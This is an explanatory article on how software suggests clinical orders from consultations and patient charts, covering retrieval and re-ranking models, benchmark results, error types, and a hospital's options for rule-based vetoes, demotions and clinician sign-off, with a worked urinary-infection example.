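# Human oversight and rule-based re-ranking of AI-suggested clinical orders

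## What is an AI-suggested clinical order, and what can go wrong with it?

A clinical order is an instruction that a clinician enters in a patient's electronic health record for a drug, a test, a procedure, a referral or a follow-up visit. Clinicians write and sign orders in the part of the record called order entry. Pharmacists, laboratory staff, radiographers and nurses then carry them out, mostly without having heard the conversation that led to them, so a mistake in an order can easily lead to the wrong care.

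An AI-suggested clinical order is one that software has proposed but no clinician has signed. The software uses the conversation during the consultation, the patient's chart, or both to give the clinician a short list of possible orders. As safeguards, hospitals can use fixed rules to remove orders that are incompatible with the patient or move them down the list, and can have a clinician confirm each order before it takes effect.

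Researchers at Oracle Health, a maker of health record systems, recommended this pairing in two October 2025 papers. *JEDA* (Singh, Saikia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that retrieves orders directly from conversation. The paper advises hospitals to filter the model's output with rules on allergies, current medications, recent laboratory results and the local formulary (the list of drugs that a hospital or insurer makes available). *OG-Rank* (Singh, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a second model that re-ranks a list of candidate orders. Its examples of reasons to reject a candidate include pregnancy, blood-thinning treatment and implanted devices. Both papers require a licensed clinician to confirm any recommendation before anyone acts on it. Neither paper measured whether the rules or the confirmation prevent errors.

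### The path of an order

*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example consultation. A doctor tells a patient with worsening heart failure to start Lasix (a brand of furosemide, which makes the kidneys shed excess fluid), 40 milligrams a day. For the patient's diabetes, the doctor wants a hemoglobin A1c, a blood test of average sugar levels, in about a month. For his reflux, the doctor tells him to continue omeprazole, 20 milligrams a day. The correct output is two orders, one for Lasix and one for the A1c test. The omeprazole instruction sounds almost exactly like the Lasix one, but it calls for no order because the patient already takes omeprazole and the doctor has not explicitly renewed it.

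Carbon Health's *Delivering Real-time Clinical Orders using AI* (2025) describes how the American clinic company's live system turns conversation during an appointment into suggested orders. The software first gathers the specialty, the reason for the visit, the patient's demographics, the transcript so far and any orders already placed during the appointment. A small model then looks for a moment when the clinician has expressed an intention to order something. If it finds one, a second model, trained only on that type of order, drafts a suggestion. The last step checks the draft against the clinic's catalogue to confirm that the drug exists, the dose is within limits, and the clinic can order it. The sequence takes less than eight seconds and occurs three to five times per appointment.

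"Lasix, 40 milligrams a day" is still too incomplete for a pharmacy to fill. A catalogue may list furosemide (Lasix) as tablets of several strengths, an oral liquid and an injection, and the order also needs a route, a quantity and a start date. Products differ in how they divide this work between the software and the clinician. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes suggestions as "memory aids". With the integration switched on, the health record matches each suggestion to the available orders and the clinician completes it. In *Product Pulse*, Abridge promises suggestions that already fit the hospital's catalogue and preference lists. At Carbon Health, the clinician adds the suggestion to the orders, edits it or skips it.

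The clinician then signs the suggestion, which turns it into an order and makes the clinician responsible for it. The signature may come some time after the suggestion. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reports that Epic, the largest American vendor of health records, presented its customers with a design in which orders from the visit collect in a "shopping cart" for the clinician to review and sign at the end. A doctor may then sign several orders at once, some of them based on remarks made at the start of the visit.

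Once the two orders are signed, the furosemide order goes to a pharmacist, who checks the dose and its compatibility with the patient's other drugs before dispensing the furosemide. A nurse then gives it on a ward, or the patient takes it at home. The A1c order goes to the laboratory without pharmacist review.

### Order sets, warnings and AI suggestions

Clinical decision support is any software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or suggestions when they make decisions. Hospitals already used many software tools to support order entry before AI suggestions were introduced, and the safeguards for AI suggestions borrow from those tools.

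An order set is a fixed list of orders that a hospital prepares for a common situation, such as an admission for heart failure. The clinician ticks the orders that apply. Every patient admitted with heart failure starts from the same list, and a committee can check it for mistakes before anyone uses it.

Unlike suggestions, warnings appear after the clinician chooses an order. If the doctor in the example selects ibuprofen for the patient's sore knee, the record may display a warning, because ibuprofen can worsen heart failure. The clinician can usually override the warning and order the drug anyway. Some warnings are hard stops, which the clinician cannot override or can override only with separate approval.

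AI suggestions arrive before the clinician has entered anything, and the list changes with the patient and what is said in the room, so no committee can review it in advance. Any safeguard therefore has to act on each list as the software produces it, and Singh and colleagues use rules to do this. The rule about ibuprofen stays much the same but applies earlier in the process. It can either veto ibuprofen, removing it from the candidate list before the doctor sees it, or demote it below all the compatible candidates.

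Some AI-suggested orders record what the clinician said, while others are inferred from something the clinician only hinted at. Singh and colleagues built JEDA for both, and contrast the command "order a chest X ray" with a remark that the cough has worsened and "we should check for pneumonia". Vendors mostly describe their products as capturing stated intentions, and Microsoft tells clinicians to speak clearly with intent to place an order. Clinicians can check a captured order by comparing it with what they said a few minutes earlier. An inferred order is harder to check, because they have to judge whether the X-ray is a good idea at all, with the suggestion already on the screen.

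### Products in use

On February 2, 2026, Oracle Health extended its Clinical AI Agent, which already drafted visit notes, to draft orders too. According to Oracle (2026), these include orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions and follow-up appointments. Becker's Hospital Review also lists referrals. The software completes each draft using the patient's order history, the physician's favourite orders and the organisation's preferences. The physician then reviews and approves the draft.

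Two days later Epic released AI Charting, which listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders. Corey Miller, Epic's vice president of research and development, told Healthcare Dive that clinicians must review suggested orders before they are placed. Seven organisations had the tool at its release, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. By August it was live in more than 70 specialties under the name Chart with Art, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), which puts Epic's share of the American acute-care market at 43.7%.

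Smaller firms started earlier. Abridge (2025), whose software drafts notes from recorded visits, was showing medication orders inside Epic by June 2025 and has since added laboratory tests, imaging, referrals, procedures and immunizations. It also works with Oracle Health and athenahealth records.

It is hard to say how many orders begin as AI suggestions, because vendors mostly publish figures for other things. Oracle reports more than 200,000 hours saved on documentation, and Epic reports 16 million monthly uses of a feature that summarises charts. Abridge expects more than 100 million conversations in 2026 across 300 health systems, but a conversation may produce several orders or none. Carbon Health comes closest to a direct figure, reporting that by September 2025 more than 500 of its providers had used order suggestions in over 100,000 appointments. It did not publish an acceptance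 rate, but said its next goal was to improve it.

A hospital that uses AI for notes may not use it for orders. Oracle reported that clinicians at Southwest General generated about 81,800 notes in their first year with its AI agent, but that in April 2026 the hospital was still planning to add order creation.

### Six kinds of error

Published examples of real mistakes come mainly from AI-drafted notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues had physicians at the University of California, Davis, examine 356 drafts of notes from their own visits in the summer of 2024. The physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. The study did not cover orders, but several of the mistakes would carry over directly into an order.

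An AI can suggest an order that nobody intended. One draft included an order to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The physician rated it 4. In the heart failure consultation, a new prescription for omeprazole would be a milder example.

An AI can suggest the right drug in the wrong form or dose. For example, a doctor may want furosemide tablets but be shown the injection, which is roughly twice as strong per milligram. Both Oracle Health papers report difficulty with closely similar orders. Singh and colleagues found that JEDA confused formulations of the same medication and closely related imaging protocols. Variants of dose and route remained among the hard cases for OG-Rank.

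*An order can be unsafe for the particular patient.* For example, the doctor says amoxicillin and the software suggests it, but the patient is allergic to penicillin. The transcript is correct, so better transcription would not prevent the error.

*A duplicate.* A colleague ordered the A1c last week and the software suggests another.

One of the Davis drafts *omitted* a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, an error with the highest severity rating. An omitted order leaves nothing on the screen to check. Orders can be omitted because the software missed a remark, the clinician never mentioned the order aloud, or a rule wrongly blocked it.

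*An order can be for the wrong patient.* One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Relatives also talk during consultations, and software that listens has to work out whose medication they mean. A clinician can also open the wrong chart, which puts every order from the visit in another patient's record.

Taylor and colleagues found that omissions were the most common problem, appearing in 18% of the drafts. Hallucinations, meaning content that nobody had discussed, appeared in 11.5%, and real remarks that the software misplaced or misattributed appeared in 9.3%. Physicians rated the hallucinations as more dangerous, giving a 4 or 5 to 9 of the 41, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. These physicians were volunteers judging their own visits, and the proportions may well differ for orders, which are shorter and more structured than notes.

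### Which layer can see which error

A bad suggestion has to pass up to five layers before it reaches the patient: the model itself, the rules on its candidate list, the clinician, the warnings that the health record already issues when someone enters or signs an order, and, for drugs, the pharmacist. Each layer uses different information. The table shows which problems each layer could catch, though it may still miss them.

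| Error | Model | Rules | Clinician | Checks at signing | Pharmacist (drugs only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended it | Yes, from the conversation | No | Yes | No | Sometimes, if the chart gives no reason for the drug |
| Wrong form or dose | If the clinician said it aloud | Only a dose outside set limits or an unavailable form | Yes | Only a dose outside set limits | Often |
| Unsafe for this patient | If it reads the chart | If the record holds the fact | If the clinician knows or looks | If the record holds the fact | If the record or the patient supplies the fact |
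| Duplicate | If it receives existing orders | Yes | If the clinician knows of the first order | Yes | Yes |
| Omission | Yes, from the conversation | Rarely | From memory | Rarely | Rarely |
| Wrong patient | Sometimes | By luck | Yes | By luck | By luck |

Rules work best against unsafe orders, where they offer a consistency that the other layers lack. A veto on penicillins for patients with a recorded penicillin allergy gives the same answer every time. A model can take safety into account, and Singh and colleagues instruct OG-Rank to be conservative about allergies, pregnancy and much else, but its output is a score, and a dangerous drug can still score well. However, the veto works only if the allergy has been recorded. The warning at signing generally uses the same allergy list, so a missing entry disables both checks, and a hospital can't count them as independent defences.

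An allergy rule cannot detect a missing test. A re-ranking rule can help a little, since it may raise an order that the model retrieved but placed too low for the clinician to see. JEDA ranked the signed order first in 28% of test cases and among its first 20 in 91%, so there is room for re-ranking to help. But deleting and reordering suggestions cannot add an A1c that the model never retrieved. To catch that kind of omission, a hospital would need a rule that links orders, such as one that prompts a potassium test when furosemide is ordered. Otherwise the clinician has to remember the missing order, and a tidy list of suggestions may give the impression that nothing is missing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without an adequate check, includes overlooking what the machine left out.

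The rules miss wrong-patient errors for a different reason. If the doctor has the wrong chart open, the rules check the drug against the wrong person's allergies. They catch the mistake only if the two patients happen to differ in a way that some rule covers, such as when the chart belongs to a child and the order was meant for an adult. Later identity checks do not help much either. When a nurse compares the order with the patient's wristband, the two match because the order was entered in that patient's record.

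The pharmacist provides a second expert check, but was not in the room and relies on the chart to learn why the doctor wanted the drug. AI increasingly shapes that chart. Epic's tool drafts the note and queues the orders from the same conversation, so a false plan to start aspirin could appear in both, and a pharmacist who looked for the reason behind the order would find it documented. At Advocate Health, an American hospital system, an AI agent now summarises the history, medications and progress notes for pharmacists verifying medication orders, HLTH (2026) reports. A false plan left in the note can be repeated in that summary.

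## How does software choose which orders to suggest, and how often is it right?

A hospital's catalogue holds far more orders than a clinician could scan during an appointment. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (*ClinicNet*, 2020) counted 14,914 distinct orders in Stanford's inpatient records from 2008 to 2014, even after merging all doses of a drug into one entry. Software that suggests orders has to narrow a catalogue of that size to a handful.

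ClinicNet, a neural network, used only the patient's chart, including earlier diagnoses, test results and orders, to predict what clinicians would order in the next 24 hours. Wang and colleagues compared it with Stanford's order sets on occasions when a clinician had ordered something from one. Clinicians placed 32% of the orders that ClinicNet predicted and 15% of those in the order sets (precision). ClinicNet predicted 47% of the orders that clinicians placed, and the order sets included 46% (recall). ClinicNet therefore found about as many of the orders that clinicians placed, while suggesting far fewer that they did not place.

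Newer products start from the conversation. Oracle Health splits the work between JEDA, which finds the candidates, and OG-Rank, which re-ranks them.

### Finding candidates in the conversation

JEDA searches the order catalogue using an encoder, a small language model that converts text into a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a position in space. The software converts every order in the catalogue in advance. During the consultation, it converts the last few turns of talk and compares the result with each order's vector using cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. The most similar orders become the candidate list. The search takes milliseconds, partly because no large language model has to rewrite the conversation as a query first.

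"The cough worsened overnight" shares no words with "chest X-ray", so the encoder has to learn that the two are related. Singh and colleagues trained it on six months of real consultations and the orders that clinicians signed for them. The data didn't show which remarks had prompted each order, so the researchers gave GPT-5 each transcript and a signed order and had it pick out the passages that supported the order. GPT-5 also wrote a direct command for the order and a short reason. The researchers combined these into four versions of each query: the command alone, the passages alone, the command with the passages, and the passages with the reason. The training set contained about 320,000 query-order pairs.

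Training moves each query closer to its own order and further from the others. For a query q with signed order d, the encoder learns to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, d) / τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(q, d′) / τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the orders d′ in the same batch of 64 pairs. The constant τ, 0.05 in the main model, controls how heavily the closest wrong orders count. The loss nears zero when the signed order is much more similar to the query than any other order in the batch. Two patients in a batch may have the same order, such as a chest X-ray. The sum leaves out these duplicates because they would otherwise train the encoder to push a query away from its correct order.

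Singh and colleagues tested the model on about 1,400 queries from a later week. The table gives their October 2025 results as the share of queries for which the signed order was among the first k candidates.

| Encoder | First | First 5 | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEDA | 28% | 66% | 82% | 91% |
| PubMedBERT, JEDA's starting point | 8% | 24% | 34% | 44% |
| SFR Embedding Mistral, a general-purpose encoder | 13% | 37% | 47% | 61% |

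The general-purpose encoder is about 65 times the size of JEDA, so training on clinical orders mattered more here than scale.

JEDA usually finds orders close to the right one but often picks the wrong one among them. An MRI of the knee with contrast and one without have almost the same name, so their vectors nearly coincide. A doctor who tells the patient "we'll get an MRI of that knee" hasn't specified which one. Even a direct command often leaves the choice open. JEDA ranked the signed order first in 26.3% of cases with GPT-5's command alone, 33.6% with the command and supporting passages, and 22.5% with the passages alone, which come closest to ambient listening.

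Performance may well be lower in a live consultation. GPT-5 chose the passages with access to the signed order, whereas live software has to work with whatever people said in the last minute or so. Every test query also had a correct answer. In live use, a nearest-neighbour search returns its 20 candidates even when nobody wants an order, and Recall@k does not count these unwanted suggestions. Carbon Health's check for an intention to order guards against them. If each signed order supplied all four versions of a query, the 1,400 test queries represent only about 350 orders.

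### Putting the candidates in order

OG-Rank builds on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. It takes a list of 20 candidate orders and scores them one at a time. Each prompt contains the relevant conversation, any available patient facts, such as allergies or kidney function, the candidate itself and the names of the other 19. The model has to answer yes or no to whether this candidate is clearly the best first order on the list.

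A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. OG-Rank uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first position and stops there, before it has written anything. The score is the log-odds:

score = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a candidate with an 80% chance of "yes" scores 1.39, one with a 50% chance scores 0, and one with a 20% chance scores −1.39. The fast ranking sorts the candidates by these scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that models of this kind take 0.5 to 1.4 seconds to score 20 candidates one at a time, and less if the computer processes them together.

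The software then checks whether the scores point to a clear winner. It converts them into shares p that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

U = −Σ p log p ÷ log 20

U is 1 when all 20 candidates have equal shares and approaches 0 when one candidate has nearly the whole share. If the best candidate has an 80% chance of "yes" and the other 19 have 5% each, U is about 0.36. If the best candidate has only a 20% chance and the others still have 5%, U is about 0.95. When U is above 0.9, the model writes out a ranking of the whole list with a brief rationale, and this replaces the fast ranking. The software uses the fast ranking otherwise, or if the written ranking is malformed or leaves out a candidate.

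In October 2025, OG-Rank's fast ranking put the signed order first in 45% of test cases. With the written ranking available for uncertain lists, the figure was 56%. The gate opened for 45% of queries, and each of those took a further 8.8 seconds, which is longer than Carbon Health's whole sequence from conversation to suggestion. The same procedure gave very uneven results with other models:

| Model | Signed order first, fast ranking | With written rankings | Queries past the gate | Seconds per gated query |
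|---|---|---|---|---|
| OG-Rank | 45% | 56% | 45% | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B without OG-Rank's training | 25% | 25% | 5% | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 22% | 46% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21% | 35% | 71% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Reranker 4B | 31% | 38% | 100% | 13.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B wrote rankings for nearly half of its queries and gained one percentage point, so extra writing alone helps little. OG-Rank's advantage comes largely from its training. GPT-5 graded OG-Rank's practice answers on the decision, clinical sense, specificity, safety and format, and any answer with a catastrophic safety failure got the minimum safety grade.

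The gate's formula makes it good at detecting when many candidates are similarly plausible, but poor at detecting a tie between two similar orders, such as an MRI with and without contrast. If two candidates share all the probability equally, the scores don't favor either one, yet U is only 0.23. U passes 0.9 only when about 15 of the 20 candidates are equally plausible. OG-Rank's prompt may reduce this problem, because it calls for "no" when several candidates are equally good, which lowers the scores of the tied candidates. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the gate on the margin between candidates, which would target such ties directly.

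The test cases were also favourable. Singh and colleagues chose them so that the signed order was always among the 20 candidates, which excludes every case where retrieval failed. If retrieval succeeded 91% of the time, as JEDA did across the full catalogue, the 56% figure would fall to about 51% of all cases. This estimate is rough because the two papers built their candidate lists differently.

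### Writing complete orders

A general language model can start by listing the orders it finds in a transcript, without using the catalogue. The MEDIQA-OE 2025 competition tested this on 100 conversations from two collections of mostly simulated consultations. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025) reports that medically trained annotators created the correct answers by writing each order as a doctor would enter it after the visit. Their agreement with one another was 0.768, where 1 is perfect, so even a flawless system could not be expected to match all of their answers.

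The scoring paired each extracted order with a reference order and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and falls when a system invents or omits orders. The best F1 score was 81.8%, from a team that gave GPT-4 detailed instructions. Four further scores covered each order's description, type, clinical reason and supporting lines of conversation. On the average of those four, GPT-4 reached 60.2%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1%, and a version of Llama 3.2 with about three billion parameters 15.9%. Corbeil and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between size and accuracy among the open models.

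Reasons were the hardest part, with GPT-4 scoring 29.5% on them and Gemini 41.3%. Doctors often leave the reason for an order unspoken or scatter it across the visit, and Karim and Uzuner (2025) report in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025* that about a fifth of the reference orders had no reason. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the average score of their own entry, which used Llama 4, from 32.5% to 37.8%, with the largest gain in finding the supporting lines.

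The description score counts shared words, which suits clinical orders badly. If the reference order is "lasix 40 milligrams a day", an answer of "lasix 80 milligrams a day" scores 80% despite doubling the dose, because four of the five words match. The correct answer "Furosemide 40 mg daily" scores only 22%. GPT-4's description score of 66.8% therefore gives little idea of how many orders a pharmacist could safely fill.

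*CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, June 2026) sets a harder task. The system receives a hospital patient's record, with no conversation, and must decide what to order next. For a drug, it must supply the name, dose, route, frequency, duration and priority. It can search clinical guidelines and use medical calculators. Its F1 scores on three test sets were 31.8%, 23.8% and 31.9%, each slightly ahead of the best competing method. On the first set, MedChain, it found 52% of the reference orders, but only 27% of its suggestions matched one.

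For medication orders in MedChain, CAREAgent had the right drug name 51% of the time, but the right frequency only 17% and the right dose only 12%. A suggestion can therefore look correct at a glance and still be unsafe to sign. Hou and colleagues used one language model to extract the reference orders from patient records and another to judge whether the suggested names, doses and frequencies matched them. Clinicians who independently annotated 100 sampled cases agreed fairly well with those references (kappa 0.64 for MedChain and 0.71 for another test set, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One clinician reviewed 100 samples of output and preferred CAREAgent to two competitors, including on safety.

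CAREAgent has only seven billion parameters, and the leading MEDIQA-OE entries used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so their scores probably understate what the best models could do in late 2026. One indication is the performance of MIRA, an agent tested in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, June 2026). MIRA worked through emergency cases in a simulated health record with more than 85,000 options for tests, drugs and procedures. On 311 cases, it reached the recorded diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who had the same information and tools. It also requested a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the physicians. The cases came from real patients, but another AI program played the patients in conversation, using their documented histories.

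### A blinded comparison with real decisions

Software that predicts diagnoses accurately may predict orders less accurately. Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*. They used records of 707,598 visits by patients aged 65 or over at Penn Medicine, an American health system, to develop a network that predicted which diagnoses a clinician would record and which laboratory tests, imaging and consultations they would order. It did not suggest drugs.

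On visits from July 2022 to June 2023, the network had a c-statistic of 0.995 for diagnoses and 0.812 for orders. The c-statistic is the chance that the network gives a higher probability to an item the clinician recorded than to one the clinician did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Diagnoses are easier to predict partly because many, such as diabetes, are already in the chart from earlier visits. Orders vary more between clinicians. When the network gave a probability of at least 25% to a hemoglobin A1c, one of the most common tests, the clinician had ordered it 56% of the time.

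Streiffer and colleagues then asked ten primary care clinicians to review 799 of these visits, in a study published in September 2026. Each visit came with a list of diagnoses and orders from one of three sources: the general model, a version tuned on the decisions of 25 diagnosticians whom colleagues had recommended, or the clinician who saw the patient. Without knowing the source, the reviewers marked every item they disagreed with and added anything they thought was missing. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat two sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit.

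The models' diagnoses met that standard, but their orders did not. Reviewers had 1.3 more disagreements per visit with the general model's orders than with the real ones (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.6). The gap was 1.4 for the version tuned on recommended diagnosticians, so imitating them brought no improvement.

Part of the gap arose because the general model suggested more orders, which gave reviewers more to reject. Its typical list had six orders, while the typical real list had four. The models also failed the equivalence test when the researchers compared proportions, so quantity does not explain the whole gap. For every source, reviewers added no missing orders in at least three-quarters of visits, so the models' visible fault was suggesting too many orders. The study is weaker evidence on omissions, because reviewers may find it hard to notice what is missing from a finished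 list.

The result is a warning about orders inferred from a chart. It applies less to software that captures what the doctor says aloud, because the Penn model had no access to the conversation.

### Why the signed order is an imperfect answer key

Recall@k treats the order the clinician signed as the only correct answer. Developers use signed orders because they are plentiful and cost nothing to label, but these orders can mislead in several ways.

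Recall@1 counts a model's top suggestion as correct when it matches the order the clinician signed, but clinicians sometimes sign the wrong order. If a doctor signs ibuprofen for a patient with heart failure, a model that ranks ibuprofen first counts as correct, and a rule that vetoes ibuprofen makes the model's answer count as wrong. A hospital that judged its rules by Recall@1 alone could conclude that a good rule was making the software worse. Singh and colleagues expect filters to improve JEDA's top suggestion, which would hold only as long as clinicians rarely sign orders the filters forbid.

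Such cases are hard to count, but reviewers in the Penn study wanted to remove or add an order in at least a quarter of the visits that showed real decisions. Some errors are also systematic. Streiffer and colleagues warn that a model trained to imitate clinicians can copy their failure to recognise depression or dementia, and any differences in how they treat patients of different races. In 2020, Wang and colleagues gave a similar warning about past ordering habits and argued that hospitals should therefore keep order sets written by people.

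A suggested order may be acceptable even if the clinician didn't sign it. Penn's clinicians ordered a plain thyroid-stimulating hormone test at 11.1% of visits. At 8.5% they ordered a version that automatically adds a second thyroid test, free T4, when the first result calls for it. Either would do for many patients, but if the model suggests one and the clinician signed the other, the score counts a false suggestion and an omission. The same happens with near-identical orders in JEDA's catalogue, so some of its misses at rank one are probably harmless. Others could matter a great deal, such as an injection in place of a tablet, but Recall@1 gives both kinds of miss the same weight.

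JEDA's training and test pairs all start from a signed order, so they omit any order the doctor forgot. If a doctor forgot a potassium test, a model that suggested it would get no credit. Once the software is in use, clinicians may sign an order partly because the software suggested it, so their agreement with its suggestions can rise without any improvement in care.

Ferber and colleagues raise a related problem with hospital records. Charts omit some of what the doctor knew at the time, so a single recorded label can misrepresent performance. To address this, they gave physicians the same cases under the same conditions.

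Experts can also judge the options directly. For the benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (December 2025), several specialists rated each possible action in 100 cases by how far its benefits outweighed its harms, and marked acceptable alternatives. The researchers tested 45 language models, including older ones, on these cases and 1,000 variants. According to a summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the main comparison of 20 models and four medical search tools found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Omissions, which are especially hard to detect from signed orders, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

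Expert ratings of a model's advice depend on the question the experts are asked. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 patient records from Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. The model's management advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the panel found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8%.

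## How do rule-based filtering and re-ranking work?

JEDA matches orders only to the conversation. If two patients describe the same sore throat in the same words, the encoder gives amoxicillin the same score for both, even if one is allergic to penicillin. Singh and colleagues propose to account for differences between patients afterwards by applying fixed rules to the model's top candidates. Besides the safety and formulary checks, the rules could use the type of visit, the department and the clinician's favourite orders.

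OG-Rank uses patient facts when it has them, but its prompt tells the model to ignore cost and local availability, so the rules handle the formulary. Singh and colleagues also pair OG-Rank with vetoes for hazards that the prompt already mentions. This overlap is useful because a prompt can only lower a dangerous order's score, while a veto removes the order.

Neither paper sets out a procedure or explains what should happen when several rules apply to one order or when a fact is missing. The proposed inputs also serve different purposes. An allergy is a reason to keep a drug off the list, but a doctor's preference for one version of a blood test is only a reason to move that version up.

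### From candidate list to screen

A hospital could carry out the proposal in five steps, starting with the full candidate list and a copy of the relevant facts from the patient's record.

1. Check each candidate against every rule that covers it. Each check returns true (the patient has the problem that the rule describes), false or unknown.
2. Give each candidate one outcome: veto, demotion, flag or pass. A flag attaches a note for the clinician and leaves the candidate where it is. If several rules apply, the most severe outcome counts.
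3. Remove the vetoed candidates and sort the rest. Those that passed or carry a flag come first and the demoted ones follow. Within each group the model's score decides, and a fixed identifier, such as the catalogue number, settles ties.
4. Cut the list to the number of orders that fit on the screen.
5. Log the candidates, their scores, the patient facts, the version of each rule and the final list.

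Without the identifier, two orders with equal scores could swap places each time the screen refreshes, including when the doctor is about to select one.

A rule needs to specify which orders it covers, what condition the patient must meet, and what to do if the condition is true or unknown. It should identify drugs by ingredient or class, because a penicillin rule has to cover amoxicillin-clavulanate even if the catalogue lists it only as Augmentin. Standard terminologies, such as RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests, make this possible, and Singh and colleagues note that order catalogues typically build on them.

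Both Oracle Health papers recommend recording where each candidate came from. The log should also identify which version of the rules produced each list. Otherwise, if a pharmacist changes a rule in April, nobody can explain why a drug was missing from a list in March.

If a hospital also uses OG-Rank, the vetoes should probably run before it and the final sort after it. OG-Rank compares each candidate with the others, so a forbidden drug that fits the conversation well can lower the scores of safe alternatives. The sort has to come afterwards because OG-Rank may generate a new ranking, which could move a demoted order back to the top.

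The software also has to repeat the checks when the clinician accepts a suggestion, because two drugs may each suit the patient but interact with each other. In a design like Epic's shopping cart, an accepted drug may stay unsigned until the end of the visit, so the checks have to cover the cart as well as the medication list.

### A worked example

This illustrative case uses invented scores. A patient has a urinary infection and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. She once had anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction, after taking amoxicillin. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, is 28 mL/min/1.73 m², well below normal. The model has retrieved seven candidate orders, and the screen has room for three.

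Official drug information supports two of the vetoes. The FDA label for amoxicillin-clavulanate rules the drug out after a serious allergic reaction to any penicillin or related antibiotic, and the EMA's European text also rules it out for this patient. For nitrofurantoin, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises on medicines in England, sets a lower eGFR limit of 45 but allows short courses between 30 and 44 for some resistant infections. An eGFR of 28 is too low even for that exception.

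The other drug rules in the table are assumptions for the example and are not clinical advice. A hospital's pharmacists might well set them differently.

| Candidate | Score | Reason | Outcome | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate | 0.81 | Anaphylaxis to amoxicillin | Veto | None |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 0.78 | Warfarin (assumed rule) | Veto | None |
| Nitrofurantoin | 0.74 | eGFR of 28 | Veto | None |
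| Cefalexin | 0.69 | Anaphylaxis to a related drug (assumed rule) | Veto | None |
| Urine culture | 0.66 | No rule applies | Pass | 1 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0.60 | Warfarin (assumed rule) | Demotion | 3 |
| Fosfomycin | 0.41 | eGFR of 28 (assumed rule) | Flag | 2 |

The doctor sees the urine culture, then fosfomycin with a note about kidney function, then ciprofloxacin. Although fosfomycin has a lower score than ciprofloxacin, it ranks higher because the system sorts by outcome first.

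If the software had cut the list to three before applying the rules, it would have kept amoxicillin-clavulanate, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and nitrofurantoin. The rules would then have removed all three, leaving an empty screen even though the model had suggested a usable test and a usable drug. A milder rule could make the result more misleading. If the hospital demoted trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole instead of vetoing it, cutting first would make it the only suggestion on the screen, and it would look like the obvious choice. Applying the rules first would put it third, below the urine culture and fosfomycin.

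Retrieving only 20 candidates excludes other orders before filtering begins. Several strengths of one forbidden drug could fill many of those 20 places. JEDA searches fast enough for a hospital to retrieve 50 or 100 candidates, apply the rules and still show three.

Carbon Health checks each suggestion only after a model has drafted it, so there are no ranked alternatives to use if the draft fails. The company does not describe any check on allergies or drug interactions.

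### When a fact is missing

If the patient in the example had no kidney test on file, the nitrofurantoin rule could not return true or false. Software that treated the missing result as false would allow nitrofurantoin without a warning, and would make this mistake most often with new patients, because the hospital has the least information about them. Treating the missing result as true would veto nitrofurantoin for every healthy 25-year-old who had never needed a kidney test.

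An unknown result therefore needs its own outcome, which depends on the rule. A flag may be enough for an unrecorded allergy history, because the doctor can ask the patient. If a patient's pacemaker model is unknown, asking the patient may not settle whether an MRI is safe, so demoting or vetoing the order makes more sense. The software also has to distinguish a blank allergy list, which is unknown, from "no known drug allergies", which is a recorded answer.

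Some missing facts do not affect a rule's result. The British exception for nitrofurantoin requires an eGFR of 30 to 44, an uncomplicated lower urinary infection, and suspected or proven resistance to several drugs. A patient with an eGFR of 28 does not qualify, so the veto applies whatever the urine culture later finds, but whether a patient with an eGFR of 38 qualifies may depend on the culture. Even if a patient meets all three conditions, the guidance requires the benefit to outweigh the risk, which a rule cannot calculate. Demoting the order with an explanation would leave that judgment to the doctor.

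*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses four values. Its system, VerClin, turns medical guidelines into logical conditions and compares them with facts from a patient's case. Each condition is entailed, contradicted, both or unknown. "Both" covers conflicting evidence, such as an allergy list that includes penicillin and a note that the patient recently took amoxicillin without trouble.

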